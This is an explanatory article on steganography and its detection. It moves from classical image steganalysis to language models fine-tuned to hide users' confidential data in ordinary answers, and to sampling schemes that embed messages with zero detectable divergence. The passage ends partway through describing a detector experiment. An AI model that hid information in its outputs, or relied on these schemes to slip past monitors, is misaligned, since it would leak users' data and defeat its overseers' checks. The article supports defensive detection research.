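# Detecting steganography in fine-tuned language models, compared with classical steganalysis

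## Hidden messages, language models and what a detector can see

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, such as a letter, a photograph or a paragraph of text. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect such messages, usually without the secret that sender and receiver share. Both are old. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells Herodotus's story of a warning that reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. For most of this history people hid the messages themselves, but since at least 2019 researchers have also used language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write texts that contain hidden messages. In a variant that appeared in 2025, someone trains a model further so that its ordinary answers carry information from users' confidential documents without the users'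 knowledge. Such a model is hard to detect because classical steganalysis compares a suspect object with innocent ones of the same kind, and harmless training also changes how a model writes.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard setting comes from Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, who presented it in 1983 and published it in 1984. Two prisoners, by convention Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They may exchange letters, but a warden reads every one and will put them in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted. They need letters that carry the plan but read like ordinary prison mail.

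A cover is an innocent object in which a message could be hidden. A stego text is a text that carries a hidden message, called the payload and measured in bits. The key is the secret that lets the receiver read the payload. As in cryptography, the warden is usually assumed to know the method but not the key. He wins if he can tell letters with a payload from letters without one, even if he cannot read the payload. A warden who also alters the mail is called active. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a wartime censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which prompted the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

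Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that someone sent one. A watermark identifies an object's owner or origin, so its presence may be public, and an attacker defeats it by destroying the mark. Steganography fails as soon as a warden, the observer checking for hidden messages, detects that one is there.

According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prison story as a cover to draw academic attention to a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report how many missiles there were without revealing where they were. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how a sensor could send hidden information. The host country holds a decryption key and opens every transmission to check that it contains only the agreed message. If two different ciphertexts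 decrypt to the same message, the host sees the correct content either way. The receiver, who knows both encryption keys, can also see which ciphertext the sender picked, and that choice is one hidden bit. Simmons called the channel "subliminal" because the host cannot detect it even though it operates in the open. The hidden bits used up some of the redundancy that protected the message against forgery, so with 16 bits of authentication and one hidden bit, 15 bits of protection remained.

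Every channel described below hides a message in the choice between several acceptable ways to say something, a choice that an outsider assumes is random. Language offers such choices at almost every word.

### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 of them (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025, *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*). Given the text so far, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. In an example from the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. To generate a passage, a program samples a token, adds it to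 the text, computes new probabilities and samples again.

The spread of the probabilities limits how much a text can hide. In the example, one draw has an entropy (the average information in a random choice) of about 1.75 bits. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that the most efficient schemes can embed almost as many bits as the entropy of the whole response. Where only one continuation makes sense, there is almost no room to hide anything. Norelli and Bronstein report that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95% after a sentence about Britain that breaks off at "Gaius Julius".

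A neural network computes the probabilities. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers its inner layers compute while it produces text, and they depend on the prompt.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the finished model further on new examples. Companies routinely do this to make a model better at a particular task, such as summarising contracts. The base model is the model as it was before that fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the existing weights and trains a small add-on. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds nearly 17 million numbers, while a rank-16 LoRA add-on for it holds about 131,000, less than one percent as many. A steganographic model is one that somebody has fine-tuned to take information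 from its input and hide it in its output.

### Measuring a difference

A warden who has read years of prison mail has some idea of how often innocent letters take each form. Those frequencies are his reference distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far another distribution lies from it. For a suspect distribution P and a reference Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

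where the sum runs over every form x that a letter can take. Suppose that innocent prisoners sign off with "Yours" half the time and "Regards" the other half, and that Alice's code makes her write "Yours" three times out of four. The divergence is 0.75 · log₂(1.5) + 0.25 · log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the figure is 0.13.) That is the average evidence in one of Alice's letters. Forty independent letters add up to about 7.5 bits, which corresponds to odds of nearly 190 to 1 that she is using the code. If her code kept the two endings equally frequent and independent from letter to letter, the divergence would be zero and no quantity of sign-offs would give her away. The cryptographer Christian Cachin built a definition of secure steganography on this measure in 1998.

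KL divergence compares whole distributions. For a single text, the common measure is perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts the text. To calculate it, one multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each of the n tokens, takes the nth root and inverts the result. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text, equivalent to choosing among three equally likely options at every step. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, because it gave a high probability to four of the five words. Clumsy hiding forces in words that fit badly, which raises perplexity. Taking the nth root corrects for length only imperfectly, because models tend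 to give the first tokens of a text lower probabilities, so short texts score slightly too high.

A detector built on either measure needs a threshold, and it can either flag an innocent text or model (a false alarm) or let a steganographic one through (a miss). Norelli and Bronstein give an example of why the threshold can't simply be set to avoid both errors. They cut 1,000 Reddit posts to 85 tokens each, computed the probability of each under Llama 3 8B, and then hid each of three posts in 100 stego texts. The stego texts were on average less probable than the posts they hid, but still fell within the range of the genuine posts. A threshold low enough to pass every genuine post would therefore pass the stego texts too.

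False alarms matter more when steganographic models are rare. If ten out of 1,000 fine-tuned models are steganographic, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 50 of the others. Even if it catches all ten, five out of six of the models it flags are false alarms. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) chose a cautious detection rule in *Now You (Still) See Me* because wrongly flagging models places a heavy burden on whoever has to act on the result.

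### Four places for a hidden channel

The oldest approach is to hide a message in an existing text by swapping synonyms, rephrasing sentences or adjusting the spacing. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, find that such methods dominated until language models could generate text, although they carry little hidden information and statistical tests can often expose them. Normally the sender edits the text and knows about the hidden message, but there are exceptions. Anderson and Petitcolas relate that Margaret Thatcher apparently grew so tired of leaks in the 1980s that she had word processors programmed to encode each machine's identity in the word spacing, so that a minister who leaked a document would unknowingly identify himself.

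A sender using a language model doesn't need an original text, so the warden has none to find and compare. The second place to hide a message is the sampling step. The model computes its probabilities as usual, but the software that should draw a token at random uses the payload and the key to steer the draw. Whoever controls that software is the sender. In the cooperative version, Alice runs the model on her own computer, and Bob uses the same model, prompt and key to read the message. In the version that worries Rinberg and colleagues, an intruder has taken over a server that answers customers' questions and smuggles out the model's own weights inside the answers, without the customers or the company knowing. The weights haven't been tampered with, so the company can rerun the model on trusted hardware and check whether normal sampling would have produced the same tokens. A footnote in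 the paper excludes the case where the model itself is meant to leak information.

A channel can also consist of only an instruction in the prompt, in which case removing the instruction removes the channel. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave models an everyday request, a private message and a rule for hiding it, such as spelling it out with the first letters of successive sentences. The sender is whoever wrote the instruction. That may be the user, but chat products usually put a system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator, before the user's text without showing it. An operator could put the rule there without the user knowing.

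The fourth place is the weights. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first steganographic language model of this kind. An attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a tool for summaries or email replies, and has no further contact with it. A company downloads the model, runs it on internal documents, and sends or publishes the model's output. The attacker reads the published text and recovers the payload with the key. Westphal and colleagues picture a bank that runs an open model on its own machines to keep customer data from outside providers. The bank uses standard sampling software, and its prompts contain no suspicious rule.

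This differs from the prison story, in which Alice knew what she was hiding. Here the user sends the message unknowingly, so it "is hidden from the sender", as Meier and colleagues put it. The user is also the victim and the party best placed to act as warden. Simmons's treaty problem is a closer match than his prison, because there too someone had to host a device that might report more than it was supposed to.

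### Three levels of access

A defender's options depend on their level of access. At the lowest level, the defender sees only outputs, such as published reports or sent emails, and has no control over what produced them. This is the warden's position. The attacker is in the same position with a steganographic model, except that the attacker has the key. A defender at this level can compute perplexity or train a classifier on known examples, and needs a good idea of what innocent text from the same source would look like.

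At the next level, the defender can query the model and run experiments, such as sending the same request many times with different invented secrets in it and checking whether anything in the answers varies with the secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this kind of access, without a view of the internals, as typical of most current outside evaluations.

At the highest level of access, the defender has the model's weights and can record its activations. The defender can then train a probe, a small predictor that extracts a given fact from the activations, and test whether the secret is unusually easy to find inside the model. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) assumes a defender who can inspect and query the model but does not have the key.

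The literature often calls such levels black-box, grey-box and white-box, but the definitions vary. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a grey-box evaluator may see some activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of the model's actions but no internals, and white-box access covers the training data and the model's provenance as well as its weights. Even the bank doesn't have white-box access by this stricter definition, because it holds every weight of the model it downloaded but not the fine-tuning data that would show what somebody trained the model to do.

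## 1984 to 2012: comparing a suspect with a known innocent source

For centuries, a hidden message was safe only as long as nobody knew how it was hidden. *Hide and Seek: An Introduction to Steganography* (Provos and Honeyman, 2003) gives the example of a Roman general who shaved a slave's head, tattooed a message on it and sent him off once the hair had grown back. Guards who knew this method could find the message by shaving every traveller's head. A warden who knows a modern scheme but lacks the key has no such obvious place to look, so he has to test statistically whether the objects that pass him occur as often as they would if everyone were innocent.

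The warden has to decide which of two probability distributions each object came from. P_C is the distribution of covers from a particular source, such as one prisoner's letters or one camera's photographs. P_S is the distribution of objects the sender produces by hiding messages in material from that source.

### Cachin's bound on every detector

Under Cachin's 1998 definition, a scheme is ε-secure if D(P_C‖P_S) ≤ ε, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. This definition puts the innocent distribution first, while the sign-off example above put the suspect first. With the same frequencies, Cachin's order gives 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.25), or 0.21 bits instead of 0.19.

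The number ε limits every possible detector. Suppose that a warden refuses to accept any false alarms. He must then let through every letter that an innocent prisoner could write. His miss rate β is the probability that a stego letter is among those he lets through. If the sums below run over all letters x that an innocent prisoner could write, then

−D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_S(x) / P_C(x)] ≤ log₂ Σ P_S(x) ≤ log₂ β.

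The first inequality holds because the average of some logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The second holds because the warden lets all these letters through, so their total probability under P_S can't exceed his miss rate. Since the divergence is at most ε, it follows that

β ≥ 2^(−ε).

With ε = 0.1 bits, a warden without false alarms misses at least 93% of stego letters. With ε = 1 he misses at least half, and with ε = 10 the minimum is about 0.1%. A warden who accepts a false-alarm rate α faces a similar limit. Reducing each letter to a verdict of "innocent" or "stego" can't increase the divergence, so

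α · log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) · log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε.

For ε = 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, he can catch just under 10% of stego letters.

These are minimum miss rates, and a real warden may do much worse. A warden who raises no false alarms must miss at least 2^(−0.21), or about 87%, of Alice's sign-offs. He actually misses all of them, because innocent prisoners use both endings too. But evidence accumulates over many letters unless the divergence is zero. Some later schemes for language models achieve zero divergence relative to the model's own probabilities.

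### A warden with limited time

Cachin's bound applies even to a warden with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible key. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) used a game to define security against a warden with limited computing time. The warden may first draw as many samples of innocent communication as he likes. He then submits messages of his choice to a device that is either the real encoder, which hides the messages using a secret key, or a decoy, which ignores them and returns innocent communication of the same length. He has to work out which it is.

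The warden's advantage is the difference between the probability that he answers "encoder" when the device is the encoder and the probability that he gives that answer when it is the decoy. A scheme is secure if no warden has an advantage above a small limit, given a fixed amount of computing time and fixed numbers of queries and hidden bits.

A scheme can be secure under one definition but not the other. Suppose innocent prisoners like to send each other the results of a million coin flips. Alice sends a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, which looks just as random. For any given message, she can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. By Cachin's measure the divergence is infinite, because innocent prisoners send strings that Alice never could. A warden with unlimited time could try all the keys and recognise her strings. No real warden can do that, so the scheme can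 still be secure in the sense of Hopper and colleagues.

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure schemes exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist. In one of their constructions, Alice chooses among innocent samples using a keyed function whose outputs look random. If the function were truly random, her messages would have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. A warden who notices a difference has therefore distinguished the keyed function from a random one, which breaks the underlying cryptography.

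The proof depends on a perfect source of innocent samples, one that lets Alice draw several independent samples from the same point in a conversation. Hopper and colleagues call this source the weakest point of all their constructions. A person may be unable to write two independent versions of the same email, and a real warden could exploit that. Timing can also give a sender away, even if the content is flawless. A language model comes much closer to the ideal source, because a program can return it to the same point in a text and sample again. According to Yan and colleagues, the information-theoretic and computational definitions are still the two in common use in 2026.

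### The chi-square attack

Neither definition gives a warden a way to examine a photograph, because nobody knows the full distribution of photographs and the warden usually has the suspect image but not the original. A test by Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000), in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*, avoids both problems for the simplest kind of image steganography.

A greyscale image stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The sender replaces the last binary digit of that number, the least significant bit, with a bit of the payload. This changes the brightness by at most 1, which nobody can see. A pixel that starts at 100 or 101 can only end up at 100 or 101. The 256 values form 128 fixed pairs like this one, and pixels move only within their pair.

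Suppose that 90 pixels have the value 100 and 50 have the value 101. An encrypted payload has about as many zeros as ones. If the sender uses every pixel, about 45 of the 90 change to 101 and about 25 of the 50 change to 100. That leaves 90 − 45 + 25 = 70 pixels with the value 100 and 70 with the value 101. In an ordinary photograph the two counts in a pair need not match, but after full embedding they nearly match in every pair.

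The warden doesn't need the original image, because embedding leaves the total for each pair unchanged. The suspect image still has 140 pixels in this pair, so he knows that full embedding would produce about 70 of each. He measures how far the image is from that prediction with the chi-square statistic,

χ² = Σ (nᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of pixels with the even value in pair i and eᵢ is half the total for that pair. Counts of 90 and 50 contribute 20²/70, or about 5.7. Counts of 72 and 68 contribute less than 0.06. An image with 100 pairs like the original one would score about 570, and after full embedding the score would fall to around 50.

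A standard formula converts the score into a p-value, the probability that random variation alone would produce a mismatch at least this large in an image with full embedding. A high p-value means a close fit, which suggests that the image contains a message. Provos and Honeyman label the p-value "probability of embedding", but the probability that an image contains a message also depends on how common images with messages are.

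The same test works on JPEG files, the format of most photographs online. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, which measure the strength of different wave patterns in it. JSteg, the first publicly available steganography program for JPEG files, overwrites the last bits of the coefficients in order from the beginning of the file. Provos and Honeyman ran the test on a growing portion of such an image. The p-value was high at first and dropped where the message ended, so the test also showed how long the message was. They hid the first chapter of Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, about 15 kilobytes, in a photograph, and the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

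### From one statistic to thousands

The basic test fails if the sender scatters the payload over the image, as Provos's program OutGuess did, because no part of the file then has fully evened-out pairs. The warden can respond by running the test in a fixed-size window that moves across the image and adding up the results. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, Provos and Honeyman detected more than 40% of images in which the sender had changed 5% of the usable coefficients.

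A sender who knows about the chi-square test can also evade it. Most messages don't need every available bit, and Provos showed that the sender can use the spare ones to restore the original counts. But this restores only the statistic that the sender had in mind. Jessica Fridrich, a steganalysis researcher at Binghamton University, and her colleagues defeated Provos's OutGuess by measuring brightness changes at the borders between JPEG blocks, which become more abrupt when a message is hidden.

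To estimate how abrupt the transitions between JPEG blocks would have been without a message, Fridrich's group decompressed the suspect image, cropped it by four pixels and compressed it again. The new blocks straddled the old ones, so the resulting image had statistics similar to those of the missing original. In a test on 70 images, 24 of which contained messages, the group's estimates of message length were off by −0.48% on average, with a spread of 6%. The suspect image could supply its own reference only because JPEG's block structure is so regular.

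Changing a scheme to defeat one attack can even make detection easier. Böhme and Westfeld, in *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis*, studied a scheme that avoided the chi-square attack by skipping certain groups of pixels. They built a new test from the statistics that the scheme preserved. This test detected messages hidden by the scheme more reliably than the chi-square attack detected the same messages hidden by simply overwriting bits across the whole image.

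Each of these tests targets a particular scheme. A more general approach is to compute many statistics, called features, for each image and train a classifier on examples with and without hidden messages. In theory, the best detector for any false-alarm rate compares the ratio P_S(x)/P_C(x) with a threshold. Nobody can calculate this ratio for photographs, so a classifier approximates it from examples. Siwei Lyu and Hany Farid trained a classifier with 72 features on 1,800 innocent and 1,800 stego images. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 95.6% of OutGuess images hiding a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, but only 21.4% of those hiding a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

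Feature sets then grew quickly. DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a list that Fridrich's group later extended, includes a set of 486 features from 2008 and one of 34,671 from 2012. Kodovský and Fridrich (2011), in *Steganalysis in high dimensions*, explained that detectors needed so many features because senders had begun to choose their changes by minimising distortion across a huge number of statistics. HUGO, a scheme from 2010, did this in a space of about ten million dimensions. A detector that measured only a few hundred statistics would probably miss the ones HUGO had failed to protect.

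The 34,671 features come from *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012). The method removes most of the visible picture and examines the remaining noise, where small changes show up best. A simple filter might predict each pixel as the average of the pixels on either side. If those are 100 and 102, the prediction is 101, and an actual value of 104 leaves a residual of 3. The method rounds the residuals and counts how often each combination of adjacent residuals occurs. Different filters react to different disturbances, so Fridrich and Kodovský combined many of them in a model with 106 submodels, each with its own set of counts.

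The support vector machine, then the field's standard classifier, became very slow with so many features. Kodovský and Fridrich instead used an ensemble, a large group of simple classifiers. Each one learns from a random selection of the features, and a majority vote decides whether to flag an image. DDE Lab gave speed as the ensemble's main advantage. The lab found it about as accurate as a linear support vector machine or slightly better, and sometimes slightly less accurate than a more flexible kind.

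In 2021, Megías and Lerch-Hostatlot described these detectors as common "a few years ago" and already falling out of use. Neural networks such as SRNet, which also came from Fridrich's group, replaced them. These networks learn features directly from the images, so researchers no longer have to design the features themselves. Image steganalysis in 2025 and 2026 relies mainly on such networks, but they still learn from examples of innocent and stego images.

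### Why a longer cover hides less per pixel

With an imperfect hiding scheme, an image with four times as many pixels can safely hide only about twice as much data. Andrew Ker, a computer scientist at Oxford, conjectured this relationship in 2005 and proved a first version of it a year later. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) gives the rule of thumb that secure capacity is proportional to the square root of the cover's size.

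This is because KL divergence can never fall below zero, so its curve is flat where the two distributions are identical. Near that point it grows with the square of the change. If Alice writes "Yours" five times out of eight instead of six, she halves her deviation from the innocent rate, and Cachin's divergence falls from 0.21 bits to less than 0.05.

Now suppose that a sender hides m bits in n pixels. The change per pixel is proportional to m/n, so the divergence per pixel is roughly k · (m/n)², where k depends on the scheme. If the pixels are independent, the total is

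n · k · (m/n)² = k · m² / n.

To keep this below a fixed ε, the sender must keep m below √(εn/k). If an image of one million pixels can safely hide 1,000 bits, an image of 100 million pixels can safely hide about 10,000, which is a tenth as many bits per pixel.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested the law by running four detection methods on covers and payloads of many sizes, and the results followed it closely. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* later extended the law to pixels that depend on their neighbours. The law does not apply to perfectly secure schemes, whose capacity grows in proportion to the size of the cover. But these schemes require perfect knowledge of the source, which neither the sender nor the warden has for photographs, so the paper describes perfectly secure schemes for such covers as unlikely.

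The law also applies to a series of images or letters. If a sender hides the same number of bits in every letter, the evidence grows without limit, and a warden who keeps reading will eventually catch them. This assumes that the warden has an accurate reference for how innocent prisoners write. If his reference is slightly wrong, that error also adds up, and he will eventually become just as certain that innocent prisoners are hiding messages.

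### Perplexity as a test for text

Text has no equivalent of the fixed pairs of pixel values, but badly chosen word swaps raise a text's perplexity. In 2008 Meng and colleagues proposed flagging a text if its perplexity was too high under a language model trained on innocent text. Language models at the time predicted each word from the few words before it.

This works better when the sender makes bad choices more often. Suppose an innocent 20-word passage has a perplexity of 50, and one swap makes a single word 100 times less probable without affecting the others. The perplexity rises by a factor of 100^(1/20), to about 63. In a 400-word passage with the same initial perplexity, one such swap raises it only to about 50.6. Ordinary differences between writers would easily hide that increase.

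The threshold also depends on the kind of text. A model trained on newspaper articles gives high perplexities to poems and technical manuals even when they contain no payload, because they differ from the reference text.

### When the innocent examples come from another source

Image detectors have the same problem, which researchers call cover-source mismatch. A detector learns from innocent images taken with particular cameras and processed in particular ways. Another camera's sensor produces different noise, and sharpening or resizing a photograph also changes the noise. In *Universal Batch Steganalysis*, a report on work from 2011 to 2014, Pevný and Ker say such differences make all kinds of steganalysis harder.

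A simplified detector with one feature shows what goes wrong. Suppose the feature averages 10 in innocent images from the training camera and 11 in stego images, so the detector flags everything above 10.5. Innocent images from a second, noisier camera average 12, so the detector flags nearly all of them. A third camera produces smoother images, which average 8 when innocent and 9 when stego, so the detector misses nearly all the stego images. The payload raises the average by 1 for every camera, but the innocent averages differ by more than that from one camera to another.

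The subject of a photograph can also matter. Provos and Honeyman warn that a single training set may not work equally well for nature scenes and indoor photographs, and suggest training on images that resemble the suspect image. Pevný and Ker proposed ways to reduce mismatch. Adjusting for the average features of each source recovers much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. The warden must also know which images share a source and have enough innocent images from each one.

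Mismatch can also make a detector look better than it is. DDE Lab published two versions of a feature extractor that used different software for one step of JPEG compression. It warned researchers not to use one version on innocent images and the other on stego images. A classifier trained on such data would partly learn to tell the two programs apart, and its error rate would be artificially low. A good laboratory result is therefore convincing only if the payload is the sole difference between the innocent and stego examples, which is hard to arrange for fine-tuned language models.

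### When almost everyone is innocent

Even with a perfectly matched reference, rare targets lead to mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example of ten steganographic models in 1,000. Hidden messages in images may be much rarer than that. Suppose that one object in 10,000 contains a message, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. By Bayes' rule, the share of flagged objects that really contain a message is

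(0.0001 · 0.9) / (0.0001 · 0.9 + 0.9999 · 0.01) ≈ 0.009.

Among 10,000 objects, the detector flags about 100 innocent ones and on average 0.9 guilty ones, so more than 99% of its accusations are wrong. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, because the number of false alarms would stay the same. For half of the accusations to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. Steinebach, Liu and Ester (2019) write in *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* that up to 100 million images are shared on social networks a day. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about a million false accusations a day.

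Provos and Honeyman encountered this problem when they investigated press reports that people were regularly posting hidden messages on the internet. They downloaded more than two million images from eBay auctions and checked them with a program called Stegdetect, which flagged about 17,000. They also checked a million images from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, with similar results.

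A flag showed only that an image was statistically unusual, so Provos and Honeyman tried to recover the messages themselves. The steganography programs protected messages with a password, and a correct guess would reveal a recognisable header. They tried about 850,000 words on about 60 computers for the eBay images, and 1.8 million words and phrases on 230 computers for the Usenet images. They also added test images with known passwords to check that the search worked. The search found those passwords, but no hidden messages in the eBay or Usenet images.

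Some of the flagged images may have contained messages with passwords that were too hard to guess. Stegdetect also missed almost every JSteg message shorter than 50 bytes and about 60% of OutGuess images. But Provos and Honeyman cited an earlier study in which nearly 25% of passwords could be guessed from a dictionary. If many people had been hiding messages with these popular programs, at least a few should have chosen weak passwords and written messages long enough to detect. Provos and Honeyman concluded that either they had looked in the wrong place or steganography was not widely used on the internet.

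## 2017 to 2026: detectors against text written by language models

The senders Provos and Honeyman looked for had to alter an existing photograph. A sender with a language model instead generates new text, and the payload influences the choice of tokens.

The most efficient scheme of 2026 hides a 128-bit message in about 22 tokens, or roughly one sentence, when used with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019.

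For generated text, the warden also has a precise reference distribution, which he lacks for photographs. Anyone who has the language model and the prompt can compute the probability of any text under that model, so the sender can use the same distribution as a target to imitate.

### Why early codes distorted the probabilities

Yan and colleagues begin their history of modern schemes with one that Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki published in 2017. It divides the vocabulary into buckets, and the next bits of the payload determine which bucket the next token comes from. In the earlier example, a model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" (probability 0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). Suppose "all" and "the" form the bucket for 0, and "your" and "that" the bucket for 1. Because an encrypted payload has about as many zeros as ones, the sender picks "your" or "that" half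 the time, although the model would pick them only 23% of the time. The divergence from the model's choices is about 0.22 bits for this token.

In 2019 Yang and colleagues used Huffman coding, a compression method that gives more likely tokens shorter codes. Here "all" gets the code 0, "the" 10, "your" 110 and "that" 111. The sender writes the token whose code matches the next bits of the payload. Random bits start with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each.

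| Token | Model's probability | Probability with Huffman coding |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.125 |

The divergence is now only about 0.04 bits, but it accumulates across tokens. If every token in a 200-token text had probabilities like these, a warden with the same model would collect about 8 bits of evidence, or odds of roughly 250 to 1.

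Huffman coding does worst where the model is nearly certain of the next word, as with "Caesar" after "Gaius Julius" (a probability of more than 95%). The shortest code is one bit, so the sender would write something other than "Caesar" about half the time.

### How later schemes reached zero divergence

To sample a token, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, a number below 0.44 gives "all", one from 0.44 to 0.77 gives "the", one from 0.77 to 0.92 gives "your", and a higher one gives "that". The payload can influence this number without changing any token's probability, as long as the number is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

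Arithmetic coding, which Ziegler, Deng and Rush applied to language models in 2019, comes close. It reads the encrypted payload as the digits of one long number and uses that instead of a random number. But a computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the probabilities are slightly inaccurate. The scheme also uses the same randomness for several tokens, which can leak information about the payload, as *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) explains.

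Meteor, which Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, solves the second problem by encrypting the remaining bits afresh at each step. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) calls it the first practical provably secure scheme for language models. Like the proofs that Hopper and colleagues introduced, Meteor's proof assumes a warden with limited computing time. The divergence still isn't zero in practice, because Meteor rounds probabilities when it converts them into binary intervals.

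Two schemes from 2023 preserve the model's probabilities exactly. Discop, by Ding and colleagues, uses shifted copies of the distribution. In its simplest form, sender and receiver use their key to generate the same random-looking number, say 0.30. To send a 0, the sender uses 0.30 and writes "all". To send a 1, the sender adds one half, gets 0.80 and writes "your". (If the sum exceeds 1, the sender subtracts 1.) Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each token keeps its probability whichever bit is sent. The receiver also has 0.30 and can work out the bit from the token. After "Gaius Julius", both numbers would give "Caesar" at least 90% of the time, and the token would then carry no information.

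The other scheme, iMEC by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, relies on the result that a steganographic scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it amounts to a coupling of the encrypted payload and the text. A coupling links two random quantities without changing the distribution of either.

Later work mostly made such schemes faster and fitted more payload into each token. *SparSamp* (2025) replaces only the sampling step of a model and spaces out the possible random numbers, so that different messages rarely lead to the same token. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, treat the whole message as one large number and shift it by a new random amount before each token. They compared the schemes by hiding 128-bit messages in 1,000 GPT-2 texts per scheme:

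| Scheme | Year | Average divergence (bits per token) | Payload (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 2019 | 0.00195 | 5.86 |
| Adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG) | 2021 | 0.00016 | 4.81 |
| Meteor | 2021 | 0.0411 | 4.77 |
| iMEC | 2023 | 0 | 4.16 |
| Discop | 2023 | 0 | 5.58 |
| SparSamp | 2025 | 0 | 5.74 |
| Range coding | 2026 | 0 | 5.93 |

The figures for Meteor and Discop are for their higher-capacity versions. ADG refines the bucket scheme by regrouping the vocabulary before every token to make the buckets' total probabilities as equal as possible. In the example, it could put "all" with "that" and "the" with "your", for totals of 0.52 and 0.48.

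Meteor's figure of 0.04 bits per token is hard to reconcile with its proof, because a warden with the same model would again have about 8 bits of evidence after 200 tokens. The proof applies to an algorithm under stated assumptions, and a program that rounds its numbers differently may not satisfy them.

Range coding uses nearly all of GPT-2's entropy, which was about 5.9 bits per token in this test. The larger Llama-2-7B has less entropy per token, so the payload fell to 3.57 bits per token. Since the divergence is zero, the square root law doesn't apply.

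### Detectors that learn from examples

Few wardens know which model and prompt a sender used, so most text detectors are classifiers that learn from labelled examples, like the image detectors described earlier. In an August 2026 survey, Yan and colleagues list 60 such detectors, all neural networks published since 2019.

The early detectors were mostly recurrent or convolutional networks. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a running summary, so it can detect a word that fits badly with what came before. A convolutional network processes short runs of neighbouring words and detects odd phrases. Later detectors increasingly started from BERT, a model that Google had already trained on large amounts of text to fill in missing words. Researchers then only had to add a small classifier and train it on texts with and without hidden messages.

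Only five of the 60 detectors are suited to large language models, whereas most generative schemes already work with them. One of the five, from 2024, prompts ChatGPT with up to 32 labelled examples to determine whether a new sentence contains a hidden message. The other four fine-tune a large model with LoRA.

Researchers also tend to test new schemes against old detectors. The five they use most often date from 2019 and 2020. The benchmark texts are even older. Of the 60 detectors, 46 were tested on a collection of tweets from 2009 and 43 on film reviews from 2011. A scheme that passes such a test has evaded small networks on short, dated texts, which is little evidence that it would evade a warden with a current model.

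### Scores no better than guessing

Yan and Murawaki tested range coding against detectors that they fine-tuned from BERT and two versions of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They generated 5,000 pairs of texts with each of three language models. One text in each pair carried a payload, and the other came from ordinary sampling and had the same number of tokens. Each text continued the first ten words of a passage from the web. They trained the detectors on 60% of the data and tested them on another 20%.

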